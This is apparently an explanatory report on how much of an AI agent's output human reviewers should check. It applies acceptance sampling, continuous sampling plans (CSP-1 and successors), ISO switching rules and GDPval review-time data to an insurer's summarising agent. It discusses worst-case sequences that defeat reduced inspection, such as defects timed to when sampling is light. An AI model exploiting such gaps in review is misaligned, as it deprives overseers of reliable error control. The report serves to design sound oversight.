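The best-known figures come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. On 220 of these tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI model's version. Even with an instant, perfect model, an expert who reviewed its work would therefore be only 3.7 times faster. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how long the work takes if the expert asks the model once, reviews the result, and redoes the whole task when the result isn't good enough. GPT-5 drafted about 90 times faster than an expert, but this procedure made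 the work only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o, which beat the expert's version only 12.5% of the time, the procedure was slower than working without AI.

Models have improved since then. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 conference poster for GDPval reports that the top model matched or beat the experts about 74% of the time. Putting that figure into the same formula, with the other times unchanged, gives the middle column:

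| Minutes per task | GPT-5 (39% accepted) | Top model on the 2026 poster (74%) | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the draft | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Review | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Redoing rejected work | 246 | 105 | 0 |
| Total | 360 | 219 | 114 |
| Speed-up | 1.12 times | 1.85 times | 3.56 times |

The middle column slightly overstates the newer model's lead, because its 74% includes ties while the 39% for GPT-5 counts only outright wins. Even so, review has grown from less than a third of the total to half. The search model implies that review time should also shrink as models improve, but only with the logarithm of the error rate.

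The 109 minutes are a rough estimate of review time. Patwardhan and colleagues measured how long graders took the first time they compared versions of a task, and a reviewer who knows the work would probably be quicker. It is also pessimistic to assume that every rejected draft must be redone from scratch, since many need only a small repair. Lijo lets repair time range from zero to a full redo, which puts GPT-5's speed-up between 1.12 and 3.56 times. None of these calculations counts the defects that the reviewer misses.

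A newer measurement falls within that range. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who used AI on the same 220 tasks took about 23% less time than experts working alone, which makes them 1.3 times as fast. Their time included prompting, waiting, review and correction. The quality of their work doesn't seem to have suffered, since an AI model working alone matched or beat the AI-assisted work only about half as often as it matched or beat the unaided work. However, an AI judge made those comparisons, and in a check it agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 cases.

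The limit is much more severe when many agents work at once. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a collection of agent-written research with 53 items awaiting human review. At an assumed three working days each, one person would need about 160 working days. The authors think this estimate is more likely too low than too high. Some of the claims have computer-checked proofs, which the authors regard as the strongest evidence in the collection. For those claims, a reviewer still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the text says, but doesn't have to look for mistakes in the proof.

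## How many outputs in a batch must be checked before the rest can be released?

The simplest way to decide about a lot is a single sampling plan. The reviewer draws *n* outputs at random and accepts the lot if at most *c* of them are defective. Otherwise the reviewer rejects the whole lot.

The insurer's agent writes 200 summaries a day, and its reviewer has time to read 50. For lots of 151 to 280 items and a tolerable error rate of 1%, the standard American inspection tables also give a sample size of 50 (*n* = 50) and allow one defective item in it (*c* = 1), according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook. So the reviewer can release the other 150 summaries if no more than one of the 50 is defective.

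### How well the plan tells good lots from bad ones

Suppose each summary is defective with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all fifty are sound is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The chance that exactly one is defective is 50*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁹, because it could be any of the fifty. The reviewer accepts the lot in either case, so

*P*(accept) = (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ + 50*p*(1 − *p*)⁴⁹.

For other plans, the probability of accepting the lot is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0 through *c* defects in *n* draws. A plot of this probability against the error rate is the plan's operating characteristic curve. The table gives some points on it, along with two columns that assume the reviewer reads every summary in a rejected lot and corrects every defect found.

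| Error rate | Chance of accepting the lot | Average reviews per lot of 200 | Share of defects left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | 54 | 0.37% |
| 1% | 91% | 63 | 0.68% |
| 2% | 74% | 90 | 1.10% |
| 3% | 56% | 117 | 1.25% |
| 5% | 28% | 158 | 1.05% |
| 8% | 8% | 188 | 0.50% |

The 1% is the plan's acceptable quality level (AQL), the error rate that the owner of the work will tolerate. At that rate the reviewer still rejects 9% of lots and reads 150 more summaries each time, even though the agent has met the agreed standard. This 9% is the producer's risk. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot with an error rate that the owner considers unacceptable. It is 8% if the owner sets that limit at an error rate of 8%, and 28% if the limit is 5%. Textbooks usually set the producer's risk at 5% and the consumer's risk at 10%, though NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance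 Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives a typical range of 1% to 20% for both.

Baudin warns that most people misread the AQL as an upper limit on the error rate of accepted lots. The insurer's plan has an AQL of 1%, yet it accepts more than a quarter of lots with a 5% error rate.

Only a larger sample reduces both risks, and the sample size grows quickly as the acceptable and unacceptable error rates get closer. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the example of a lot of 500 with an AQL of 5%. A plan with a 20% chance of accepting a lot that is 15% defective needs 51 checks. Keeping the same 20% chance for a lot that is 8% defective takes 226 checks, nearly half the lot.

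Hald considered fixing the two risks a last resort for choosing a plan, because the conventional percentages don't depend on the size of the lot or the harm mistakes do. The insurer's break-even error rate is 1%, so at 2% each summary released unread is expected to lose 6 minutes more than a review would take. The plan still releases 74% of such lots, losing about 900 minutes on each one released. However, a team doesn't need the exact best sample size. In one of Hald's models for large lots, using half or twice the best size raises the avoidable loss by no more than about 14%.

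### After a rejection

A factory can return a bad lot to its supplier. For agent work, rejection usually means that someone reviews the rest of the lot. Defects then remain only in the unread part of accepted lots, so for a lot of *N* outputs the average share of defects left after review is

*P*(accept) × *p* × (*N* − *n*)/*N*.

This share rises with the agent's error rate at first. It then falls, because a worse agent causes more rejections and the reviewer ends up reading nearly everything. The peak is called the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL). For the insurer it is about 1.25%, reached when the agent's error rate is a little over 3%. The insurer can therefore promise its clients that, on average, no more than about 1.25% of the summaries they receive will be wrong, even if it doesn't know the agent's error rate.

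The limit holds only if someone has time to review the rejected lots. At an error rate of 5%, the plan requires an average of 158 reviews a day, which would take nearly 16 hours, but the reviewer has only five. Unless colleagues can step in or the summaries can wait, the reviewer will be under pressure to release a rejected lot anyway.

### Why a fixed percentage is a poor rule

At a given error rate, the protection from sampling depends mainly on how many outputs are checked. The size of the batch hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. Checking a fixed percentage of every batch therefore protects large batches much better than small ones. *Statistical Quality Control*, a textbook, gives an example in which 4% of the items are defective and the inspector accepts a batch only if a 10% sample contains no defects. A batch of 50 then passes 81% of the time, a batch of 200 passes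 42% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 less than 2%. By contrast, a sample of 20 gives almost the same protection for a batch of 100 as for a batch of 1,000.

But length does matter when a document has a few errors among many sound statements, as long documents often do. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) treats a generated text as a batch of claims. Suppose two of the claims are false and a checker verifies five at random. The checker misses both false claims 22% of the time if the text has ten claims, and 88% of the time if it has eighty. If the checker started out 50% confident that the text had no false claims, finding no errors in the five raises that to 82% for the short text but only 53% for the long one. Reaching 80% takes 5 clean checks for the short text and 40 for the long one.

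This agrees with the textbook, because two false claims are 20% of the short text and only 2.5% of the long one, and a lower error rate takes more checks to detect. When Bańka and Chudziak instead kept 20% of the claims false at every length, the 82% fell only to 76%. A fixed number of checks is therefore enough if a team can tolerate a few false claims in a long report, but the number has to grow with the report's length if a single false claim would spoil it.

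The study confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test any agent. Bańka and Chudziak assembled their texts from claims in two fact-checking collections and used the collections' labels as a perfect checker. The 50% starting point is also low for a good agent. If 95% of its eighty-claim reports contain no false claims, checking five claims and finding none false raises the probability that a report has none to only 95.6%, so the check is hardly worth making.

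### Stopping early

A reviewer who finds three defects in the first ten summaries can reject the lot without reading the other forty. Double and sequential plans allow this kind of early decision.

In a double plan, the reviewer takes a smaller first sample and draws a second only if the first is inconclusive. For the insurer's lots, the standard tables give two samples of 32. The reviewer accepts the lot if the first sample has no defects and rejects it if there are two or more. If there is exactly one, the reviewer checks 32 more summaries and accepts the lot only if none of them has a defect. The chances of acceptance are almost the same as with the single plan, at 89%, 26% and 8% for error rates of 1%, 5% and 8%. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer checks about 40 summaries on average before deciding, instead of 50, which saves an hour a day.

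A sequential plan lets the reviewer accept or reject the lot after any review, once the results are clear enough. The reviewer keeps a score that compares how likely the results so far would be at an unacceptable error rate and at an acceptable one. With rates of 8% and 1%, and the same two risks as the insurer's single plan, the reviewer accepts the lot if the first 33 summaries are sound. Each defect raises the number of sound summaries needed by about 28, and the reviewer rejects the lot if a second defect appears within the first 26 reviews. If the agent's error rate is 1%, the lot has a 72% chance of being accepted at the 33rd review.

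The disadvantages, as NIST points out, are that the rules are more complicated and the amount of checking each day is unpredictable. The varying workload may matter little to a reviewer with other work, but it makes staffing harder.

The most thorough application to AI-related work concerns data annotation, in which people label examples for training and testing models. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, compared sampling plans with the more usual approach of estimating the error rate from a sample. For batches of 1,000, a sequential plan with a cap on its length took up to 50% fewer checks. They also simulated the methods on two published datasets with known errors, using a strict standard that treats 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable:

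| Average checks | News sentences, 6.4% defective | Film reviews, 2.0% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the error rate to within one percentage point | 803 | 992 |
| Single plan | 585 | 682 |
| Sequential plan with a cap | 92 | 462 |

The sequential plan saved much more on the news data, which were clearly bad. The film reviews fell between the two thresholds, where a decision takes longer to reach, so a cap on the number of checks is important. Under a looser standard, the sequential plan without a cap averaged 620 checks on the film reviews, about twice as many as the single plan. Klie and colleagues also found that a double plan usually saves nothing over a single one unless the reviewer may stop partway through the second sample.

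Part of the headline 50% saving comes from deciding only whether to accept or reject a batch, which doesn't reveal its error rate. A team that wants to compare *p* with *k/L* still needs to estimate that rate, and estimates from small samples are rough. If the true rate is 5%, a hundred checks leave a margin of about four percentage points either way. The results also come from calculations and simulations that assume independent errors, and Klie and colleagues recommend trying the methods in real annotation projects.

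### How many clean reviews would justify stopping?

A sampling plan decides whether to accept one lot, but a team may also want to know when an agent's record is good enough to stop reviewing its work altogether. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no defects in *n* reviewed outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* when *p* is small. A reviewer therefore needs 299 clean reviews in a row to claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to claim that it is below 0.1%.

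The 95% means that an agent with an error rate of 1% or more would produce such a record at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this agent's error rate is below 1%.

An agent can be released from review only if its error rate is below *k/L*. Showing this takes about 3*L/k* clean reviews. Each review takes *k*, so the total is about 3*L*, equal to the loss from three escapes, however long a single review takes. For the insurer that is 1,800 minutes, or six days of the reviewer's time. If the true error rate is 0.1%, stopping review then saves 5.4 minutes per summary, which recovers the 1,800 minutes in less than two days. A team whose agent produced ten outputs a week would wait about seven months for the same evidence. If an escape meant a loss of 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the insurer's reviewer would need sixty days, and the vendor might well have replaced the model by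 then.

Many good agents would fail this test. An agent with an error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of passing 299 reviews without a defect. If one defect is allowed, the required number of reviews rises to 473, and that agent's chance of passing rises to 32%. A team that restarts the count after every defect may review a satisfactory agent for a very long time.

A small batch also cannot provide this much evidence about itself. If two of the 200 summaries are defective, the reviewer must read 155 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

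### When a sample says nothing about the rest

If every output fails independently at the same known rate, a bad sample is no reason to review the other 150 summaries, as the all-or-none rule implies. The statistician Alexander Mood proved in 1943 that, under those conditions, the number of defects in the sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot.

*The Validity of Sampling Theory* (Barnett, 1991) derives the result for a lot whose number of defects follows a binomial distribution and a sample drawn at random from that lot. Averaging over all possible lots gives exactly the distribution that the inspector would have got by sampling straight from the process. If a sample of *n* outputs contains *r* defects, the expected number in the whole lot of *N* is *r* + (*N* − *n*)*p*, where *p* is the process's defect rate. The second term, the expected number of defects in the unread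 outputs, doesn't depend on *r*.

*Statistical Quality Control* gives an example with lots of 50 from a process that is steadily 4% defective. The inspector checks five items from each lot and rejects the lot if any is defective. This rejects 18.5% of the lots, but the accepted ones are still 3.6% defective on average. The small improvement comes entirely from the five items found to be sound, since the other 45 are still 4% defective on average.

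A sample reveals something about the lot because it is part of the lot. Barnett was replying to an article that took Mood's result to mean otherwise. More importantly for agent work, Mood's result holds only when the error rate is known. When the rate is uncertain, a bad sample is evidence that it is high, and therefore that the unread outputs are worse than the reviewer thought. This is why the rule about 299 clean reviews works. As the record grows and the rate becomes better known, the reviewer learns less about the unread outputs from each new sample.

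Sampling lot by lot remains useful if the lots differ in quality. Suppose the insurer's agent has an error rate of 0.5% on nine days out of ten and 10% on the tenth, when the claim files arrive as poor scans. The costs, in minutes per day, are:

| Policy | Review | Escapes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 1,740 | 1,740 |
| Review everything | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Check 50, accept with at most one defect | 408 | 425 | 833 |
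| Review everything on the bad days only | 120 | 540 | 660 |

The last row requires the reviewer to know in advance which days are bad. The sampling plan comes fairly close to that row's results without this knowledge, because it accepts 97% of the good lots and only 3% of the bad ones.

A team can use its past samples to check whether the error rate differs between lots. If samples of fifty contain one defect on average and the error rate never changes, about one sample in 56 should have four or more defects. If one in ten does, some lots are much worse than others, and it makes sense to read the rest of a lot after a bad sample.

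### Errors that come in groups

A shared cause of errors often affects only part of a lot. The agent may misread one template, or misunderstand an instruction early in a session and repeat the mistake until the session ends. A reviewer then learns less about the lot from ten summaries from that session than from ten from different sessions.

Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, use a standard correction for this in health surveys, where people in the same village tend to be alike. If the reviewer checks *m* outputs from each group, the design effect is

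*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

and *n* reviews are worth only *n/D* independent ones. The correlation ρ is 0 if outputs from the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always all sound or all defective. For the insurer's fifty reviews, the effective number is:

| Where the 50 summaries come from | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sessions, one from each | 50 | 50 |
| 10 sessions, five from each | 36 | 17 |
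| 5 sessions, ten from each | 26 | 9 |
| 1 session | 8 | 2 |

Reading more summaries from the same few sessions doesn't make up for this. The effective number stays below the number of sessions divided by ρ, however large *m* is, so five sessions with ρ = 0.5 can never give more information than ten independent reviews.

In *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013) applied this to checks of household records kept by health workers in Rwanda. They wanted to distinguish areas with 5% of records wrong from areas with 25% wrong, and assumed ρ was 0.1. Checking 20 records was enough if each came from a different worker, but they needed 30 if the records came from five workers and 136 if they came from only two.

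The insurer's reviewer should therefore spread the sample across as many sessions, templates and hours as possible. Reading only the first fifty summaries of the morning could easily miss a fault that began at noon. Estimating ρ is harder. Hund and colleagues found that the usual assumptions about it didn't match vaccination data, and Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues found that underestimating it does the most harm when the sample comes from few groups.

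### A proposal for pull requests

In July 2026 a practitioner proposed on tianpan.co that teams use the factory system almost unchanged for agents' pull requests and other output, but offered no trial data. The team would set an AQL for each type of output, such as 4% for cosmetic faults in generated documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions, and take the sample size from the standard tables. If three of fifty sampled pull requests were defective, a person would review the rest of the lot and audit what the same workflow had recently merged. The team would also follow the tables' rules for tightening or relaxing inspection over time.

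Acceptance sampling is clearly better than reading whatever looks important, because the team must state the error rate it will tolerate and decide beforehand how to respond to a bad sample. Auditing earlier work is also sensible, because a fault that shows up this week may have started last week.

Sampling saves less work for small teams. The post opens with a team whose agents produced forty pull requests in a week. If two of the forty are defective, someone has to read 31 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, so the team might as well read them all. For refund decisions, the proposed error limit is 0.1%. An agent that gets 1% wrong, ten times that limit, still has a 61% chance of getting fifty in a row right, so fifty correct decisions are very weak evidence that an agent meets the limit.

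## How should the review rate change as an agent builds up a record?

Under a single sampling plan, the insurer's reviewer reads 50 summaries a day however good the agent's record is. In 1943 Harold Dodge published a way of tying the amount of review to recent results, for factories whose products come off a line one at a time. His continuous sampling plan, CSP-1, has two rules:

- Review every output until *i* in a row are free of defects.
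- Then review only a random fraction *f* of outputs, and return to full review at the first defect.

Suppose the insurer sets *i* at 50 and *f* at 10%. A new agent must produce 50 sound summaries in a row. After that the reviewer reads one in ten, about 20 a day, until one of them is defective.

### How much work the plan takes

Dodge assumed that the error rate *p* is constant and that defects are independent. Assume also that the reviewer finds and corrects every defect in the outputs they read. Each attempt at a clean run succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ⁱ and otherwise ends at a defect. The reviewer therefore finds an average of [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ]/(1 − *p*)ⁱ defects before a run succeeds. Finding one defect takes 1/*p* reviews on average, so full review lasts for

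*u* = [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ] / [*p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ]

outputs. During sampling, the chance that an output is defective and the reviewer reads it is *fp*. Sampling therefore lasts for *v* = 1/(*fp*) outputs, of which the reviewer reads *fv*. The long-run share of outputs reviewed is (*u* + *fv*)/(*u* + *v*), which simplifies to

*F* = *f* / [*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ].

Only unread outputs can still contain defects, so the share of defective outputs after review is *p*(1 − *F*). Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives these formulas along with those for more than a dozen later plans. For the insurer's plan they give:

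| Error rate | Average length of full review (outputs) | Average length of sampling (outputs) | Share reviewed | Defective after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57 | 2,000 | 12% | 0.44% |
| 1% | 65 | 1,000 | 16% | 0.84% |
| 2% | 87 | 500 | 23% | 1.53% |
| 4% | 167 | 250 | 46% | 2.16% |
| 6% | 351 | 167 | 71% | 1.74% |
| 10% | 1,930 | 100 | 96% | 0.44% |

The last column rises and then falls. Sampling ends when the reviewer finds one defect. Because the reviewer reads one output in ten during sampling, each cycle of full review and sampling lets nine defects through on average, whatever the error rate. The cycle is long with a good agent, because sampling seldom turns up a defect, and with a bad agent, because it rarely produces 50 sound outputs in a row. The cycle is shortest, at a little over 400 outputs, when the error rate is about 4%. Nine defects in that many outputs is about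 2.2%, which is the plan's average outgoing quality limit (AOQL).

A reviewer who can read 50 summaries a day can keep up on average if the error rate is below about 2.2%. But the workload is uneven, because sampling takes two hours a day and full review would take twenty. During full review, the insurer has to slow the agent down or let summaries wait for review.

Many pairs of *i* and *f* have the same AOQL. For an AOQL of 1%, the insurer could read 20% of summaries after 71 clean reviews, 10% after 109, or 5% after 151. Dodge chose between such pairs by how soon sampling would find a defect if the error rate suddenly rose. If it rose to 10%, the chance of finding no defects in the next 200 summaries would be 2% when reading 20% of them, 13% when reading 10%, and 37% when reading 5%.

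### If the error rate isn't constant

Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that CSP-1 still guarantees a limit when the error rate can change in any way at all, though a different one from Dodge's. The limit is

(1 − *f*)/(1 + *if*),

which is 15% for the insurer's plan, seven times the AOQL. The nine escapes per cycle explain this figure too. The shortest possible cycle has 50 sound outputs, followed by nothing but defective ones until the reviewer finds one, which takes ten outputs on average. Nine of the 60 outputs are then escapes.

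Someone would have to know when the reviewer was sampling to produce that sequence. White (1965), in *Markovian Decision Models for the Evaluation of a Large Class*, calculated such limits by treating nature as a decision maker who can submit defects at will. Hryniewicz calls this opponent an omniscient "evil demon" and considers the conditions hardly realistic.

A team using agents can still produce a weaker version of that sequence by accident. It may test a new agent on easy claims, then give it the difficult ones as soon as the agent qualifies for lighter review.

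Hryniewicz prefers a milder case that Hillier analysed in 1964, in which the process runs at an acceptable error rate and then suddenly jumps to a bad one. Under the insurer's plan, Hillier's analysis gives at most about eight more expected escapes after the jump than the AOQL would allow, however large the jump and whenever it happens. The insurer should therefore expect no more than about 12 escapes in the 200 summaries after a jump, compared with 30 at Lieberman's limit.

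The insurer can also limit the damage by holding back each block of ten summaries until the reviewer has read one. If that one is defective, the reviewer reads the other nine before starting full review. This is the CSP-5 plan from *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959). It lowers the worst case from 15% to 8.4%, and if a broken tool suddenly spoils every summary, the insurer releases none of them. It makes almost no difference when the error rate is steady.

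Wald and Wolfowitz had proposed another solution in 1945. The reviewer reads one summary from each block of ten and, after finding a set number of defects, reads all the summaries left that day. If one defect is enough to trigger the full reading, the reviewer misses on average at most nine defective summaries out of the day's 200, or 4.5%, whatever order the defects come in. But every day starts with sampling, even if the day before had many defects. Hryniewicz notes that under this plan the share of defects left after review keeps rising with the error rate, so it protects least against the agents that make the most errors.

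### Less abrupt rules

Hryniewicz considers CSP-1's return to full review after a single defect its weakest point, because frequent switching makes the work hard to organise. At a 1% error rate, the insurer's break-even point, the reviewer would return to full review about every five days.

Under Dodge and Torrey's CSP-2 (1951), the reviewer returns to full review only if a sampled defect is followed by another within the next *k* sampled outputs, where *k* usually equals *i*. With the insurer's numbers, full review then starts about every 18 days, but the AOQL rises from 2.2% to 2.9%. CSP-2 also reacts more slowly to a breakdown. If every summary suddenly becomes defective, about 18 get through before full review starts, twice as many as under CSP-1. Dodge and Torrey therefore added CSP-3, which brings the number back to nine by having the reviewer also read the four outputs after a defect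 and start full review if any of them is defective.

Another weakness is that the reviewer keeps reading 10% of the work even if the agent rarely errs. Multi-level plans lower the sampling fraction in steps as the record grows. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling of a Stream* (2011), which preserves an old American military standard, includes one such plan, CSP-T. In the military version, the fraction falls from *f* to *f*/2 and then *f*/4, and the reviewer returns to full review after any defect. If the insurer required 50 clean reviews at each step, an agent with an error rate of 0.1% would have 2.8% of its work reviewed in the long run, compared with 10.5% under CSP-1. But at the lowest level the reviewer reads only one summary in 40, so if the agent got worse, an average of 39 defects would get through before the reviewer found one.

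The opposite problem is that full review may never end. An agent with a 10% error rate would need an average of 1,930 reviews to get 50 sound outputs in a row. The military standard therefore limits how long full review may last. When that limit is reached, inspection stops until someone has corrected the process. For an agent, that would mean taking it off the task until someone has fixed its instructions or tools.

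Belyaev (1975) made it harder to leave full review by luck. Under CSP-1, an agent with a 2% error rate has a 36% chance of passing at the first attempt, and its earlier failures don't count against it at the next. In Belyaev's plan, each defect adds *i* to the number of clean reviews still required. If an agent makes more than one error per *i* outputs, that number grows faster than clean reviews reduce it, so in the long run the agent stays in full review. A team could set *i* to *L/k*, which is 100 for the insurer, to keep every agent above the break-even error rate under full review. Bourke's plans of 2002 and 2003 base the switches on the spacing between several defects, using running totals like those in charts that detect a rise in errors. For the same AOQL, they return to full review less often than CSP-1 and CSP-2.

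### Switching rules for lots

The standard inspection tables for lots, which gave the insurer its sample of 50, also come with rules for changing the amount of inspection. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the rules of the international version:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive lots rejected |
| Tightened to normal | 5 lots in a row accepted |
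| Tightened to no sampling at all | 5 lots rejected while on tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | A switching score of at least 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 lot rejected |

Tightened inspection usually keeps the same sample size but allows fewer defects, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. For a plan that allows one defect or none, each accepted lot adds 2 to the switching score and a rejected lot resets it to zero, according to *Attribute Sampling Plans*. The insurer's agent would therefore need 15 accepted days in a row to reach the score of 30 required for reduced inspection. An agent with an error rate of 0.5% has a 67% chance of doing so in its first 15 days, and one with a rate of 2% has a 1% chance. This test is much stricter than the 50 clean reviews required by CSP-1.

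The switching rules make the plans better at separating good work from bad without a larger sample under normal inspection. In *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D*, Brown and Rutemiller calculated how often an earlier military version of the plans accepts lots in the long run. One plan has an acceptable quality level (AQL) of 0.4%, takes a sample of 125 and allows one defect. Used alone, it accepts 91% of lots with an error rate of 0.4% and 74% of lots with twice that rate. Brown and Rutemiller calculated that the switching rules lower these figures to 86% and 43%. The rules therefore also reject more lots that just meet the standard, and Japanese manufacturers in particular complained that the rules were too severe.

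Skip-lot sampling goes further than reduced inspection and leaves some lots uninspected. It is CSP-1 applied to batches instead of single items, as SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* explains. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the first new edition since 1999, adds skip-lot sampling to the switching rules. A producer and its product must first qualify, and the inspector chooses at random which lots to skip. According to Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026), "supplier" in the revised rules also covers internal suppliers that pass work from one process to another. A team's own agent is closer to an internal supplier than to an external one.

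Skipping whole lots saves the effort of setting up a review, such as an expert refreshing their memory of a project's background. It works less well for agents when a fault affects a whole day's work. If the reviewer inspects one day in four, a broken database link that lasts a day will go unnoticed three times out of four. Reading even one summary every morning would catch it.

### Does CSP-1 ever cost less than Deming's rule?

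In 2000, Cassady, Maillart and colleagues demonstrated Deming's all-or-none rule with an economic model of CSP-1. The average cost per output is *pL* − *F*(*pL* − *k*), the same straight line as before, so at a known, constant error rate, either full review or no review costs no more than CSP-1. Hryniewicz concludes that sampling can be optimal only if the error rate varies over time around the break-even point.

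The choice of *i* then matters a great deal. Anscombe (1958) suggested setting it so that the reviewer reads half the outputs when the error rate is exactly at break-even. With *f* at 10% and the insurer's break-even rate of 1%, that makes *i* about 219. The average cost per summary, in minutes, is:

| Error rate | Review everything | Review nothing | CSP-1 with *i* = 50 | CSP-1 with *i* = 219 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
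| 0.5% | 6 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2% | 6 | 12 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 6 | 30 | 15.8 | 6.0 |

Fifty clean reviews are clearly too few for the insurer, because they let a bad agent back into sampling too easily. Requiring 219 takes slightly more time per summary with a good agent but far less with a bad one, counting both reviews and missed errors. If the agent spent half its time at a 0.5% error rate and half at 5%, in long stretches, CSP-1 with *i* = 219 would take about 4.9 minutes per summary, compared with 6 for full review and 16.5 for none. Both fixed policies do worse because the team can't tell in advance which stretch it is in.

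Hryniewicz's earlier analysis, from 1988, divides production into long segments whose quality varies at random. The best plans then have a very large *i* and a very small *f*, because the opening review establishes whether the segment is better than break-even and later reviews add little information. He also argues that a future standard should begin with sampling instead of full review. That makes sense for a factory process that is usually good, but much less for a new agent whose error rate is unknown.

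### What counts as one record?

There appears to be no published trial of CSP-1, skip-lot sampling or the ISO switching rules on agent output, so applying them to agents means reasoning from their assumptions. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which is on a fairly similar subject, combines ratings from AI models with a smaller sample of expert reviews and calculates how many of each a study needs. This helps a team estimate quality at a single point in time, which is a different problem from changing the review rate as results come in.

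The ISO standard treats each production process separately, as tianpan.co does each workflow. For an agent, the process includes the model, its instructions, its tools and the kind of task. Combining different kinds of task in one record can be expensive. Suppose 80% of the insurer's summaries are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 20% are disputed claims, with a rate of 8%. The overall rate is 2%. Under CSP-1 with *i* = 50 the results are:

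| | Share reviewed | Defective after review | Disputed claims defective after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record for all summaries | 23% | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| A separate record for each kind | 28% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Keeping separate records adds a little review and removes about two-thirds of the escapes, because the disputed claims are under full review most of the time.

A team can also separate its records too finely. If the insurer distinguished 20 kinds of claim, it would need at least 1,000 reviews, or 100 hours, before it could sample all of them. Separating kinds makes sense only if their error rates or escape costs probably differ a lot.

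### New versions and new tasks

A new model version is a new process, so strictly the count should start again. Restarting requires about 45 more reviews from the insurer's reviewer than continuing to sample, or 270 minutes. If the new version gets half its summaries wrong, continuing to sample would let through nine defects on average before the reviewer found one, a loss of 5,400 minutes. Restarting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a failure is more than about 5%. A smaller decline would have to be more likely to justify restarting, because the agent would soon return to sampling even after a restart.

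A shorter check of 20 summaries may be enough after a minor change, such as a reworded prompt. It will almost certainly reveal a problem if the agent now gets half its summaries wrong. It can miss a moderate decline, because an agent with a 10% error rate has a 12% chance of producing 20 sound summaries in a row.

Each new kind of task should have its own record from the start, because success with routine claims is weak evidence that an agent can handle disputed ones. Moving an agent to harder work just as review becomes lighter accidentally recreates Lieberman's worst case, in which quality drops when inspection is reduced.

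### When results arrive late

The formulas assume that the reviewer knows the result of each review before the next output goes out. If the insurer instead releases summaries during sampling and reads the sampled ones a day later, another 200 go out under light review after each defect that should have ended it. This raises the worst long-run share of defects from 2.2% to about 2.8%. The delay does far more damage if every summary is suddenly wrong, because about 189 then escape instead of nine. If the work can wait, the insurer can prevent this by holding each block until the reviewer has read its sample.

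Late results can also distort the count of clean reviews. If several people review in parallel and the team counts results as they come in, the quickest reviews are counted first, and these may well be of the easiest outputs. The agent could then reach 50 clean reviews before anyone has finished checking its difficult work. The team should count outputs in the order the agent produced them and wait for missing results.

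Customers find some defects only after release. If a customer finds a fault in a summary that the reviewer passed, the run that included it was not clean, and an agent that qualified for sampling on that run should return to full review. A fault in an unread summary is harder to interpret, because customers report only some faults and CSP-1 has no rule for faults found this way. It is still evidence about the agent and should not be ignored. A cautious team could treat it as a defect found in sampling, but would then return to full review more often than the formulas predict, because the formulas count only defects that the reviewer finds.

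### Short runs

The long-run formulas understate the amount of review in a short project, because every project begins with full review. If the insurer uses an agent with a 1% error rate for only 200 summaries, the reviewer will read just over 40% of them on average, compared with 16% in the long run. The extra review also lets fewer defects escape. The ASTM standard therefore includes CSP-F, a version for short runs that requires fewer clean reviews before sampling begins.

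The switching rules for lots need an even longer series. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Sampling Procedure for Inspection by Attributes* (2000), which reproduces the scope of the 1999 ISO edition, is meant mainly for series long enough for the rules to apply. With one lot a day, the insurer's agent could qualify for reduced inspection in three working weeks. With one lot a week, an agent would need 15 weeks, so it would never qualify if the vendor replaced the model every three months.

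## How soon can a rise in the error rate be noticed?

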